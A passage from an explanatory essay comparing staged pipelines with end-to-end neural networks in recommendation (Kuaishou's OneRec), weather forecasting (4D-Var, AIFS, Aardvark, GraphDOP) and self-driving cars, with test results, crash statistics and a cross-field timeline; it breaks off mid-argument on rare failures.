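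Filters have a similar advantage. When a user mutes a word, every post containing it should disappear immediately, and a network that has learned to avoid muted words can't guarantee that. Speech recognisers needed contact lists from outside the network for a similar reason.

X's pipeline has since grown. A May update (X, 2026) includes several new sources of candidates, classifiers for spam and rule-breaking, and a module that places advertisements away from sensitive posts.

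### Kuaishou's attempt to merge the stages

In 2024 researchers at Meta proposed treating a user's actions as a sequence, as a language model treats words, but they still handled retrieval and ranking as separate tasks. Kuaishou tried to replace both with one model, OneRec, which generates the identifier of a video the user might like.

The identifiers make this computationally practical. A clustering program gives every video three numbers, each from 1 to 8,192 in one version. The first represents a broad group of similar videos, the second a smaller group within it, and the third a still smaller group within that. This allows about 550 billion combinations (8,192³), enough for Kuaishou's billions of videos, but the model chooses among only 8,192 options at a time. It follows many promising branches at once and produces 512 candidates.

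The first version, described in *OneRec* (2025), raised total watch time by 1.68% in a test on 1% of Kuaishou's main traffic. The *OneRec Technical Report* gives more detail about a later version, which Kuaishou tested for a week on 5% of users of its main app and of a lighter one, Kuaishou Lite. The model worked alone for one group of users, while for another a separate reward model, trained to predict each user's preferences, selected from its output. The last column compares this second group with the old pipeline running without its cache (explained below).

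| Measure | OneRec alone | With selection | With selection, against the old pipeline without its cache |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time in the app, Kuaishou | +0.01% | +0.54% | +0.20% |
| Time in the app, Kuaishou Lite | +0.06% | +1.24% | +0.55% |
| Likes, Kuaishou | −2.00% | +2.43% | +0.88% |
| Likes, Kuaishou Lite | −2.64% | +1.49% | −1.71% |

Without the selection step, the single model matched the whole old system on time spent, but users liked fewer videos. Nearly all the improvement came with the selection step, in which a second model scores the 512 videos that the first one proposes. This arrangement is close to the old stages of retrieval and ranking.

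The cache accounts for much of the remaining gain. At busy times, Kuaishou's old system saved computation by showing leftover candidates from a user's earlier requests. OneRec replaced only this cached traffic, so the test compared fresh recommendations with stale ones. When the comparison group always got fresh recommendations from the old pipeline, the gain in time spent in the app shrank by more than half.

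The stronger argument for OneRec is its lower running cost. Kuaishou reports that storing data and passing it between stages took more than half of the resources for running its old pipeline, and that OneRec costs 10.6% as much to run. *UniRec* (2026) reports that a single generative system at the shopping site Shopee answered in 110 milliseconds, against 266 for the multi-stage one, and brought in 4.76% more orders. Stages that once saved computing time can evidently waste it when a single model needs only a few steps to find good candidates.

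Training was harder to simplify. OneRec learned from videos that people had watched, but the old system had chosen those videos, so imitation alone could not take OneRec much beyond it. Kuaishou therefore added reinforcement learning, using the reward model's scores. At first, this raised the share of the model's identifiers that matched no real video to more than half. Adding a reward for valid identifiers brought the share that matched real videos up to 95%.

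Kuaishou also moved a business rule into training. Without a filter, OneRec showed many more clips from "content farms", which repackage other people's videos. Lowering the reward for these clips reduced their exposure by 9.59% without hurting watch time. So a network can learn such rules, but changing them then requires more training, whereas a filter only has to be edited.

By mid-2025 OneRec handled about a quarter of requests in Kuaishou's main feeds and all requests in its local-services section, which sells things like restaurant deals. In a test of its successor, described in the *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025), people used the apps more, but views of newly uploaded videos fell by 44.7% on Kuaishou and 36.7% on Kuaishou Lite. A platform that stops showing new videos will eventually lose the people who make them, and a week-long test of watch time would hardly show that loss.

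*Multi-Decoder OneRec* (2026) describes how engineers dealt with this at Kwai Brazil. They added separate output parts for watch time, sharing and new videos, each with a fixed quota of candidates. Views of new videos rose by about 2%. OneRec was meant to replace the pipeline, but in this system it is the main retrieval stage, followed by ordinary ranking and re-ranking stages. It supplies 57% of what users see.

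### Working out the present weather

Weather services have a different problem, because they have to estimate today's weather before they can calculate tomorrow's. Rivera (2026), in *Predecir el tiempo directamente desde las observaciones*, points out that observations don't provide this estimate directly. A ground station measures the temperature two metres up, a balloon records a single vertical profile, and a satellite measures radiation at certain wavelengths. Large areas have no instruments.

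The stage that fills the gaps is data assimilation, which combines new observations with the previous forecast. Suppose the forecast for a town was 14°C, with a typical error of 1 degree, and a thermometer there reads 16°C, with a typical error of 0.5. The best estimate weights each figure by one over its squared error, so the thermometer counts four times as much and the result is 15.6°C. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) does this for the whole atmosphere with a method called 4D-Var. In simplified form, it looks for the starting state x that minimises

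(x − x_b)ᵀ B⁻¹ (x − x_b) + Σᵢ (yᵢ − Hᵢ(xᵢ))ᵀ Rᵢ⁻¹ (yᵢ − Hᵢ(xᵢ))

Here x_b is the previous forecast, yᵢ is the set of observations at time i, and xᵢ is the state the physics model reaches at time i when started from x. Hᵢ converts that state into what the instruments would have measured, such as radiation. B and Rᵢ describe the expected errors of the forecast and the observations. To find the minimum, 4D-Var sends the mismatches backwards through a simplified physics model, much as backpropagation does, but it corrects the starting state rather than a set of weights. According to *GraphDOP* (2024), 4D-Var takes in over 20 million observations every 12 hours and needs a great deal of computing and careful tuning.

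The result is called the analysis. A physics model then steps it forward in time using equations for the movement of air and heat. Finally, post-processing corrects systematic errors and produces local forecasts, sometimes with help from regional models and human forecasters.

### The physics model goes first

Neural networks replaced the physics model before they replaced assimilation. Google DeepMind's GraphCast and ECMWF's AIFS (Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System) learned from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that ECMWF made by running assimilation over decades of observations. *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025) notes that machine-learned models now rival or outperform physics-based ones, but most still depend on analyses from conventional assimilation for both training and forecasting. ECMWF began running AIFS regularly in 2025, alongside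 its physics model.

*AI and physics-based weather forecasting* (2026) compared the physics model with AIFS at weather stations and found that the uncorrected physics forecasts were better in all three regions and at every forecast range. After statistical post-processing, a final step that takes little compute, AIFS was better in the tropics, while the physics model generally remained better farther north.

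Assimilation lasted longer partly because there is no record of the true state of the whole atmosphere to train on, only ERA5's estimate of it. A speech recogniser, by contrast, can learn from transcripts. Many instruments also have short records, so a network has few examples from which to learn how to interpret their readings.

### From observations to forecast

*End-to-end data-driven weather prediction* (Vaughan, Markou and colleagues, 2024) replaced the entire forecasting chain with a system called Aardvark Weather. One module estimates the present state from raw observations, another steps it forward a day at a time, and a third produces local forecasts. The paper compared Aardvark's forecasts for 2018 with those of GFS and HRES, the leading American and European physics models, using ERA5 as the truth.

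| Quantity | Aardvark against GFS | Aardvark against HRES |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature near the ground | Better at every range | Nearly as good at longer ranges |
| Wind near the ground | Similar to day 4, then better | Better from day 7 |
| Temperature about 1.5 km up | Better at every range | Better from day 8 |
| Pressure pattern about 5.5 km up | Worse to day 8 | Worse to day 8 |

Aardvark used only about 8% of the observations available to the conventional systems. But its grid points were about 150 kilometres apart, and the test reduced the physics models' much finer forecasts to the same grid. Aardvark's long-range forecasts were also blurred, which squared error rewards. A sharp storm forecast in the wrong place is penalised twice, once where it was predicted and once where it occurred. Aardvark's better scores after day 7 may therefore overstate how useful its forecasts were.

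The local results are more persuasive. For temperatures in the United States, Aardvark matched the national service's forecasts, which combine over 30 models with human judgement. Training all three modules together for a particular region reduced temperature errors by 3% to 6%. Vaughan and colleagues compare this with ECMWF's latest upgrade, which took a large team more than a year and improved surface scores by 2% to 6%.

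Limits on computing power helped keep recommendation in stages, but in weather forecasting they favour the end-to-end network. *End-to-end data-driven weather prediction* (2025) reports that a full Aardvark forecast takes about one second on four graphics processors. HRES needs roughly 1,000 hours on one node of a supercomputer.

Aardvark makes forecasts without the old pipeline, but its training relied on data from that pipeline. The observation records were too short, so Vaughan and colleagues first trained the modules on ERA5. They also kept a designed intermediate representation, a gridded map of the atmosphere, so they could train each module separately before joining them.

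### The position in 2026

ECMWF's own experimental system, GraphDOP, uses no reanalysis, even in training, because it learns to predict the next 12 hours of observations directly from the previous 12. Boucher, Alexe and colleagues (2026), in *AI-DOP*, tested it on June 2022. Its error for temperature near the ground started at 1.8 degrees, against 2.4 for the physics model at the same resolution, and stayed lower until day 4. Higher in the atmosphere, the two were equally accurate for the first day or so, and then the physics model was better. GraphDOP did worse in winter, perhaps because it had too few observations of things like snow.

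Forecasts have a lot to gain from replacing assimilation. *AI-Direct Observation Prediction*, a set of slides from April by Boucher, Alexe and colleagues (2026), includes an estimate that better forecasting models could add one or two days of useful range, while better starting conditions could add four or five. ERA5 uses less than 5% of the available observations. The slides also state that AIFS "still has a hard dependency on 4D-Var".

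Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext 3* still uses the analysis but adds recent satellite images to its input and also trains on station readings. This allows a new forecast every hour and corrects some errors inherited from the analysis. ECMWF upgraded both its physics system and AIFS in May 2026, and its *Newsletter No. 187* (2026) describes the aim as combining their strengths rather than replacing physical modelling.

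In November, *From observations to forecasts* (2026) announced that ECMWF was bringing its observation-only forecasts into real time. Running forecasts every day creates problems that testing on old data doesn't. Boucher and colleagues list faulty readings, failed instruments, and new satellites that were not in the training data. Engineers will have to handle these even if a network does the whole calculation.

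## The dispute over end-to-end driving

Self-driving car companies, like weather services, now have networks that can go from raw measurements to a final output. The car companies disagree about whether to rely on such a network alone. Waymo, the leading driverless-taxi company in the United States, keeps separate modules, detailed maps and an independent check on every path its software proposes. Tesla and the British company Wayve want one network to do nearly the whole job.

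### The modular stack

*The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes the traditional design as a pipeline with four main stages. Perception takes data from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) and outputs a list of objects with their positions and speeds. Prediction estimates where each object will go over the next several seconds. Planning chooses a path and speed for the car, and control converts these into steering, throttle and brake commands. Many systems also compare the sensor data with a high-definition map that engineers make in advance, to locate the car precisely.

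Suppose a car is travelling at 12 metres per second and a pedestrian appears beside a parked van 30 metres ahead. The perception module estimates that she is two metres from the car's lane and walking towards it at 1.4 metres per second. The prediction module calculates that she will enter the lane in about 1.4 seconds. The car would reach her in 2.5 seconds, so the planner brakes. If the perception module classifies her as part of the van, the planner receives only a stationary object and may not slow the car.

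The planner usually had more hand-written rules than any other stage. Nebot and Berrio Perez say its main weakness is the long-tail problem, where unusual situations are so varied that engineers can spend years adding rules without covering them all.

### From camera to steering wheel

End-to-end driving is older than most of the modular systems. In 1989 Dean Pomerleau of Carnegie Mellon University published ALVINN, a small network that steered a van. It took a 30-by-32-pixel camera image and a coarser image from a laser range finder as input. It had one hidden layer of 29 units, and each of its 45 main output units stood for a steering direction. ALVINN followed a 400-metre path through the campus at half a metre per second.

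In 2016 NVIDIA trained a convolutional network with about 250,000 weights on 72 hours of human driving. The network converted a camera image into one number, the inverse of the turning radius, which is zero on a straight road. It didn't control speed. On a typical drive in New Jersey, the car steered itself about 98% of the time. To calculate this, NVIDIA's engineers counted each human takeover as six seconds of human steering, so ten takeovers in ten minutes would give 90%. They excluded lane changes and turns from one road to another from the calculation.

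The newest direct systems are vision-language-action models. Developers start with a model that already handles images and text, then train it to output a driving path. Waymo's research model EMMA, from 2024, is built on Google's Gemini. Vanhoucke's Waymo slides, *Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving*, show that EMMA takes in camera images, a command such as "turn left", and the car's recent motion. It outputs a series of points for the car to drive through, written as text. It can also list the objects and lanes around the car.

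EMMA used no lidar or radar, estimated distances poorly and needed a lot of computing power. Waymo did not use it in its taxis. Dmitri Dolgov, Waymo's co-chief executive, told Understanding AI that a single model of this kind is easy to start with but "wildly inadequate to go to full autonomy safely and at scale".

### Why copying drivers is not enough

NVIDIA's network, EMMA and ALVINN's successors all learned by imitation. Its weakness is that good drivers rarely get into trouble, so their recordings contain few examples of getting out of it. If a network steers slightly too far right, the car ends up nearer the kerb than in almost any recording. The network's next decision is then less reliable and may take the car even closer.

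Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell worked out in 2010 how bad this can get. Let ε be the chance of a mistake at each decision in a familiar situation, and let a trip have T decisions. In the worst case, a mistake at decision t puts the car in unfamiliar territory and spoils every decision after it. The expected number of spoiled decisions is then about

Σₜ ε(T − t) ≈ εT²/2

Suppose a car makes one mistake per 10,000 decisions and a trip takes 1,000 decisions. It would average 0.1 bad decisions per trip if it always recovered, but about 50 if it never did, because every decision after the first mistake would also be bad. Real cars fall between the two, because a small drift is often harmless.

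Pomerleau had already found a partial remedy. He shifted and rotated ALVINN's camera images so that they looked as if the van had gone off course, and paired them with the steering that would bring it back. NVIDIA did something similar with two extra cameras, one on each side of the main one.

Waymo's ChauffeurNet showed in 2018 that more data alone does not solve the problem. Mayank Bansal, Alex Krizhevsky and Abhijit Ogale trained the network on about 30 million examples, or about 60 days of continuous driving. Its input was a top-down view of the road, traffic lights and other vehicles, drawn by Waymo's perception system, rather than pixels. Even so, when trained by plain imitation, the network got stuck behind a parked car on a narrow street, or hit another one while trying to pass it.

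The three researchers then shifted recorded paths sideways and trained the network to return to the original route. Some of the altered paths ended in collisions or left the road, so the researchers also added penalties for both to the training objective. The improved network passed the parked car and drove a real vehicle on a test track, but the researchers said it was not yet fully competitive with conventional planning.

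Today's developers usually follow imitation with reinforcement learning. Nebot and Berrio Perez describe a first phase that produces a competent, human-like driver and a second that rewards safety margins, smoothness and fewer interventions, often in simulated emergencies. Waymo also has the advantage of training on situations that its own software gets into, because its driverless mileage now far exceeds its recordings of human drivers, according to its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025).

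### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

A driving system can score very well on recorded trips and still drive badly. In an open-loop test, the system receives sensor data from a recorded trip and proposes a path, which the tester compares with the path the human took. The proposed path never moves the car, so the system receives the same data next whether it was right or wrong. In a closed-loop test, the car goes where the system steers it, in a simulator or on a road.

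Simulators differ in how the other traffic behaves. In the simplest kind, the other cars repeat their recorded movements, so if the tested car brakes earlier than the human driver did in the recording, the car behind may drive into it. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) compares this to "stepping into a video replay" and recommends simulated traffic that reacts.

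Hu, Yang and colleagues built UniAD, the best-known research system of 2023, by connecting networks for tracking objects, mapping the road, predicting movements and planning a path, then training them together. In an open-loop test, its planned path over the next three seconds was on average 1.03 metres from the human driver's, about half the distance for an earlier camera-based system. This was good evidence that a system can keep its modules and still benefit from end-to-end training.

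The test turned out to be weak. Later that year, Zhai and colleagues built a small network that received only the car's recent motion and a command such as "turn left", with no camera images. On the same dataset, its distance error was about 20% lower than that of camera-based systems, although the camera-based systems' paths led to fewer collisions. Most recorded cars continue their recent motion, so a system without camera images can predict their paths well.

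Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues showed the opposite problem in 2023, when their mostly rule-based planner won the nuPlan challenge, a competition based on real driving data. The rule-based part follows the centre of the lane and sets its speed with a formula, published in 2000, for keeping a safe distance. It simulates all 15 combinations of five target speeds and three sideways positions, then picks the one that scores best for safety, progress and comfort. The table compares it with a learned planner from the same team, on scales from 0 to 100.

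| Planner | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score, with reacting traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Learned network | 86 | 54 |
| Rules | 42 | 92 |
| Hybrid (the winner) | 84 | 92 |

The hybrid used the rules for the first two seconds of each path and a network for the rest. The planner made a new path long before two seconds had passed, so the network's part hardly affected how the car drove and mainly raised the open-loop score.

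The challenge gave every planner a correct map and a list of objects, so the result applied only to planning, not to driving from pixels. Learned planners have since caught up on that narrower task. In 2025, a team at Apple trained one entirely by having simulated cars drive among copies of themselves for 1.6 billion kilometres. It used no human driving data, yet it beat the previous best systems on three benchmarks, including nuPlan. The method resembles AlphaGo Zero's self-play and avoids the imitation problem because the cars learn from their own mistakes.

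Systems that drive from camera images have also improved quickly in closed-loop tests. On Bench2Drive, a set of 220 short simulated routes, UniAD completed about 16% successfully, while SimLingo, a vision-language-action model from 2025, completed 67%. SimLingo learned by imitating a rule-based program that could read the exact position of every vehicle from the simulator. An engineered system thus supplied the training data for its replacement, as Stockfish did for the chess network that learned from its evaluations.

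*Continuous Actions from Discrete Minds* (Yao, Xie et al., 2026) explains one way a vision-language-action model can do well in an open-loop test and fail on the road. Some models choose each movement from a fixed list, much as a language model chooses its next word. This introduces small rounding errors, which barely change the distance from the recorded path in the test. Once the car follows its own decisions, the errors accumulate and the steering becomes jagged.

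Yao and colleagues' model, LaPla, outputs continuous values instead. On recorded data, it reduced the error in the later part of the path by about 16% compared with the best earlier models of this type. In NVIDIA's closed-loop simulator AlpaSim, it raised the success rate by 33 percentage points. But its developers trained it in stages rather than all at once. They first trained a separate network on the shapes of plausible paths, then froze it while the main model learned to drive. They argue that learning both together overburdens the model.

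### What the companies argue

**Waymo** trains its modules together, which fits Anguelov's definition of end-to-end. The modules exchange learned lists of numbers, but they also output descriptions of objects, their attributes and parts of the road layout that other software can read. Waymo uses these descriptions to check the car's decisions, run simulations efficiently and calculate rewards for reinforcement learning. A fast module locates objects by combining camera, lidar and radar data, and a slower one based on Gemini interprets the whole scene. For example, if a vehicle is burning beside an open lane, the slower module can suggest another route.

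In its August 2026 post on its ten lessons, Waymo argues for "fewer, larger models" and criticises the many small modules of early self-driving cars as "modular spaghetti". But it also insists on lidar, radar, high-definition maps and a separate validation layer. This layer checks each proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws, and blocks any that breaks a limit or risks a collision. Waymo calls this choice "non-negotiable" for driverless service.

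Waymo describes the validation layer as AI-based and partly trained by reinforcement learning, so it is not simply a set of hand-written rules. Its independence from the driving model matters because the layer can keep the car from taking a dangerous path that the model generates, provided the two systems don't make the same mistake.

Tesla went further in removing hand-written code. According to Nebot and Berrio Perez, version 12 of its Full Self-Driving software, released in 2024, replaced thousands of lines of rules with one network that turns camera images into driving commands. Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's head of AI, said that the modular approach had been easier to debug, but that "codifying human values was really difficult". For example, a driver may cross into an empty oncoming lane to avoid a deep puddle. Engineers would struggle to write a rule for how deep the puddle must be and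 how far away the next oncoming car must be.

Tesla also has a commercial reason to avoid lidar. Nebot and Berrio Perez cite an estimate that the hardware on a Waymo vehicle costs about ten times as much as a Tesla's. Tesla sells cars to the public and can't easily add that much to the price, whereas a taxi company can spread the cost over many rides.

Wayve licenses its driving model to carmakers rather than running its own fleet. "We want to make full self-driving possible for any vehicle," its chief executive, Alex Kendall, told Reuters in an interview that appears in Claims Journal's *Wayve Courts Automakers With AI Driving System That Learns Like Humans* (2026). The model therefore has to work with many combinations of sensors and chips, and without a detailed map of each new city. Wayve reports successful tests in hundreds of cities for which it had not prepared such a map.

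Vijay Badrinarayanan, a vice-president at Wayve, argues that hand-programmed safety logic "becomes brittle" in situations nobody predicted. Nissan plans to put Wayve's system in a van in Japan by March 2028. Its technology chief, Eiichi Akashi, called the system the "most advanced" but said it was hard to see how it makes decisions.

NVIDIA runs two complete driving systems side by side in the software it developed with Mercedes-Benz. One is a model from its Alpamayo family, which reasons about the scene before choosing a path. The other is a classical modular stack that engineers can trace step by step. When NVIDIA presented the design in January 2026, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that a separate evaluator lets the learned model drive when confidence is high and otherwise hands control to the classical stack. This gives the car a fallback, but NVIDIA has to maintain both systems,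 and the evaluator must detect when the learned model is in a situation it can't handle.

Mobileye, an Israeli supplier of driver-assistance systems, makes the most detailed case for modules. In a 2024 essay, its founder Amnon Shashua and chief technology officer Shai Shalev-Shwartz argued that end-to-end training only moves hand-written logic from the car's software to the preparation of training data. For example, human drivers often roll through stop signs, so someone has to decide which recordings to exclude. Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz also noted that ChatGPT calls a calculator for difficult arithmetic, and argued that carmakers should likewise connect their models to specialised tools where precision matters.

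Mobileye's argument about sensors is stronger. A network that receives camera, radar and lidar data together may learn to rely on whichever is easiest to use and neglect the others, so Mobileye prefers separate subsystems. If two subsystems each missed a dangerous obstacle once in 10,000 hours, and their failures were independent, both would fail in the same hour only once in 100 million hours. Independence is again doubtful, because heavy rain can affect every sensor at once.

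The company also publishes a formula for the smallest safe distance behind another car. If the rear car travels at v_r and the front car at v_f, the distance is

d = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)² / (2b) − v_f² / (2B)

Here ρ is the rear car's response time, a is the most it might accelerate before responding, b is the least it will then brake, and B is the hardest the front car might brake. If the result is negative, the required distance is zero. If both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second, the response time is half a second, and a = 2, b = 4 and B = 8 metres per second squared, the safe distance is about 40 metres. A program can check this for any proposed path, no matter how a network produced it. But the check depends on perception, and is useless if the car has failed to detect the vehicle in front.

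### Where the positions have converged

All five companies use large neural networks, and the main differences are in what they put around them.

| Company | Main driving system | What supplements or checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Three modules trained together | Readable outputs, maps, lidar, radar, validation layer |
| Tesla | One network using cameras | Remote operators for its robotaxis |
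| Wayve | One network for many types of sensor | A safety map of the traffic around the car |
| NVIDIA | A reasoning model | A classical stack and an arbiter |
| Mobileye | Several networks joined by designed logic | Separate sensor subsystems and formal safety rules |

Understanding AI says both sides probably exaggerate their differences. Without its fast sensor module, Waymo's system would be close to Tesla's or Wayve's, and Wayve's own diagram includes a "safety expert sub-system" that the company has hardly explained. Investors have rewarded Wayve and Tesla for presenting their systems as radically new, which gives both companies a reason to play down any modules.

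The German supplier Bosch also trains separate perception, fusion and planning networks together. Yoshida reports in *Has Waymo Gone End-to-End AI?* that Bosch's technology chief had no clear answer when asked at a conference how readable the connections between these networks were. In any jointly trained system, training can change what the modules pass to one another, and engineers may no longer be able to tell what it means. Waymo's readable outputs reduce this problem, but the decoder also receives the learned numbers, so it may not have used the list of objects, even if the list is correct.

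The remaining dispute is therefore mostly about sensors, maps and independent checks. Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs Waymo's onboard software, told Axios that "pure end-to-end systems are not able to meet our safety bar" (*Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*). Neither the interview nor Waymo's accompanying post includes measurements to support this. Axios also notes that the standards Waymo recommends would favour the company with the longest record.

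### The crash record

Waymo reports that its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five metropolitan areas through June 2026. It compares their crashes with those of human drivers in the same places.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
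| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |

The last row represents about three crashes where human drivers would have had 58. Waymo did the analysis itself, but it used crash reports that federal rules require and published a list of them for others to check. The least certain step is an adjustment for human crashes that nobody reports to the police. Waymo applies it to the injury figures but not to the other two rows, using a national estimate that 32% go unreported.

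An independent study found a smaller but still large advantage. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, examined about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 68% fewer crashes of the kind people normally report to the police. The reduction was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was 4% higher than the human rate. The study itself, *Rise of the machines*, found that Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers.

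Tesla has far less driverless experience. It began removing the safety monitors from its robotaxis in January 2026. In July, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'* (Compton, 2026) reported the company's claim of a clean record. By the end of September the total was nearly 2 million miles, and *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026) counted 24 driverless crashes in federal reports. About three a month occurred from May to July, so Tesla's claim depended on what it considered "notable".

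Motorhead's crash count should be read with care, partly because Motorhead is a critic of Tesla. The count amounts to about 12 crashes per million miles, but it includes minor bumps, so it can't be compared with Waymo's 0.67 injury crashes per million miles. Even the injury reports vary a great deal. One entry in The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash* is labeled "hospitalization", but it describes a car that hit a pothole at about 29 miles per hour and a passenger who reported seeking medical care.

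The same caution applies to Tesla's Cybercab, a purpose-built robotaxi. *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026) covers the car's first two months in service. According to Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi*, four of the eight crashes happened during driverless taxi service, at no more than about 8 kilometres per hour. The two crashes with reported injuries happened in high-speed tests with a test driver.

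The reports that Motorhead collected also describe five crashes in which a remote operator was driving the Tesla, three of them since January. In at least four, the car had stopped or could not continue by itself. Motorhead found no such case in more than 2,700 reports from Waymo and Zoox, another robotaxi company. These crashes are weak evidence of how well Tesla's network drives, but they show that it sometimes needs a person to take over.

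Two million miles is too little to compare Tesla with Waymo. At Waymo's rate, a fleet would have one or two injury crashes over that distance, so a single extra crash would greatly change the result. To show with 95% confidence that it had a lower serious-injury rate than the human benchmark of 0.21 per million miles, a fleet would need to drive about 14 million miles without a serious injury.

### What would settle the question

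More mileage would show which company's cars are safer, but not why. Waymo's cars use lidar, radar and detailed maps, while Tesla's robotaxis rely on cameras. The companies also serve different areas, expand at different speeds and use remote staff differently. If Waymo's cars crash less, any of these differences could be the cause, rather than its modular software.

Waymo's total mileage doesn't come from a single design either, because the company changed its software while accumulating those miles. Phil Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon, told Yoshida that a robotaxi with an end-to-end system is "a completely different vehicle" and that its maker cannot assume the old safety data still applies.

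A fair test would give two systems the same car, sensors, map, training data and computing power. One would use modules with readable outputs, and the other would use a single network. Each would drive with and without a validation layer, since an independent check could help either design. The first trials would run in a closed-loop simulator where other traffic reacts to the car, on scenarios that neither development team chose.

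Road trials would take much longer. If two fleets have injury crash rates of λ₁ and λ₂ per million miles, the distance each must drive for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, at the usual 5% significance level, is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · (λ₁ + λ₂) / (λ₁ − λ₂)²

in millions of miles. If one design had Waymo's present rate of 0.67 and the other had half that, each fleet would need about 70 million miles. A difference of a quarter would take about 330 million miles per fleet, more than Waymo had driven in total by June 2026. Simulation will therefore have to supply most of the evidence, which makes it important to check that simulated crashes match real ones.

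The companies could answer parts of the question much sooner. Waymo could publish how often its validation layer rejects a path, and simulate what would have happened if the car had followed the rejected paths. Wayve's model accepts different sensors, so the company could test the same network with and without lidar. This would separate the argument about sensors from the one about modules.

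## How long the replacements took and what came in between

Road trials may take years to settle the argument about driving. Most of the other fields have longer records, and their dates show that the change came unevenly. The table below counts from the first use of a deep neural network within the old pipeline, because many of these pipelines already used simpler statistical learning. The dates are accurate to about a year.

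| Field | First deep network in the old design | First end-to-end system to match it | First large deployment | Parts that remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition | 2011 | 2015 on read text, by 2018 at Google | 2019, Google's Pixel phones | Frequency-band features, added language models, lists of names |
| Translation | 2014 | 2016 | 2016, Google | Search, with a length correction |
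| Image classification | 2012 | 2012 | No clear date | Almost nothing |
| Object detection | 2013 | 2020 | 2024–2026, YOLO releases | Duplicate removal, on some chips |
| Semantic role labelling | 2011 | 2015 | No clear date | Parsers, for people who want the parse |
| Go and chess | 2015 (Go), 2020 (Stockfish) | None without search | None without search | Search |
| Speech translation and voice agents | Every stage is already a network | 2025, on many tests | On sale by 2026 | The whole cascade, in many products |
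| Recommendation | By 2016 | 2025 | 2025, Kuaishou | Filters, and a second model that selects |
| Weather | By 2024 | 2024, for some quantities | None | Data assimilation |
| Driving | A direct system came first, in 1989 | Disputed | 2024, Tesla's driver assistance | Maps, lidar and independent checks at Waymo |

### Two years in translation, eight or more in speech

In translation, the hybrid period lasted about two years. Researchers added neural network scores to the phrase-based decoder in 2014, and Google started using a single neural network in its public translation service in 2016.

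In speech recognition, eight years passed between the first strong hybrid and Google's first end-to-end product, and other companies took longer. *VenoMave* (2020), a paper on attacking speech recognisers, names Amazon's Alexa among the commercial systems that used hybrids. *Have best of both worlds* (2021) reported that hybrids still dominated many commercial applications. It is not clear when that changed. *Measuring the Accuracy of Automatic Speech Recognition Solutions* (2024) says that most commercial services use hybrids, but it relies on Li's 2021 survey.

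### What explains the difference

One possible explanation for why some replacements took longer than others is the supply of paired data, meaning recorded inputs with their correct outputs. Phrase-based translation already learned from pairs of sentences, so a neural network could train on the same data. Hybrid speech systems also learned from text without recordings, which was harder to use in end-to-end models. Recordings paired with translations are even scarcer, and cascades have lasted in speech translation. But plentiful data has not been enough in other fields. Video apps record billions of views, Go programs can generate as many games as needed, and every human driver produces sensor readings paired with steering, yet all three fields kept part of the old structure.

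Speech and translation both had an agreed score, so agreement on a score can't explain why replacement took a different length of time in each. It does help explain driving, where open-loop scores misled researchers, and recommendation, where nobody can measure satisfaction directly. Games don't fit this explanation well, because they have the clearest score of all and their systems kept search.

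The need to limit computation favoured staged pipelines in some fields and end-to-end systems in others. Recommendation systems had to narrow the catalogue before ranking it to keep computation manageable. In speech, the single network was hundreds of times smaller than the server system, which helped it reach phones. Weather services still run data assimilation, even though a full end-to-end forecast takes about a second.

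Deployment demands best explain why end-to-end learning took longer to replace pipelines in speech than in translation. The attention networks that translated so well need the whole input before they start. That works for translation, where the user submits a finished sentence, but people dictating a message expect to see words immediately. Speech companies therefore had to wait for good transducers, which produce words as the audio arrives. They also had to handle new names and subjects, and *A Comparison of Hybrid and End-to-End Models for Syllable Recognition* (2019) notes that adapting an end-to-end system to a new vocabulary was relatively expensive. Voice agents don't fit this explanation, because many companies still use cascades for them even though a single model replies faster.

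The improvement still possible after the first network was introduced may matter as much as the factors in the table. In speech recognition, a network in the acoustic stage removed about a third of the errors, and the best single networks later removed roughly another fifth. In object detection, learned features nearly doubled accuracy, and moving the other stages into the network added less than four points. A company with a good hybrid system had less reason to rebuild it. Ten fields that borrowed methods from one another are too little evidence to prove any of this, but enough to rule out a single cause.

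### The argument from rare failures

Some researchers expected, for mathematical reasons, that end-to-end training would fail on demanding tasks. The best-known argument for this is *On the Sample Complexity of End-to-end Training vs. Semantic Abstraction Training* by Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2016), who both worked at Mobileye. Their example was a car that must almost never fail.

Let ε be the highest acceptable failure rate. A system that fails at twice that rate gets through 1/(2ε) examples, on average, before its first failure. A tester who sees only whether the whole system succeeded therefore needs on the order of 1/ε examples to tell an acceptable system from one that is twice as bad. If the limit is one failure in a billion, the tester needs about a billion examples.

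Now suppose the car hits another vehicle only if several things go wrong together, such as the camera detector and the radar detector both missing it. Call these events z₁ to z_T. The argument assumes that earlier misses make each further miss at most c times more likely, so that

P(all miss) ≤ cᵀ · P(z₁) · P(z₂) · … · P(z_T)

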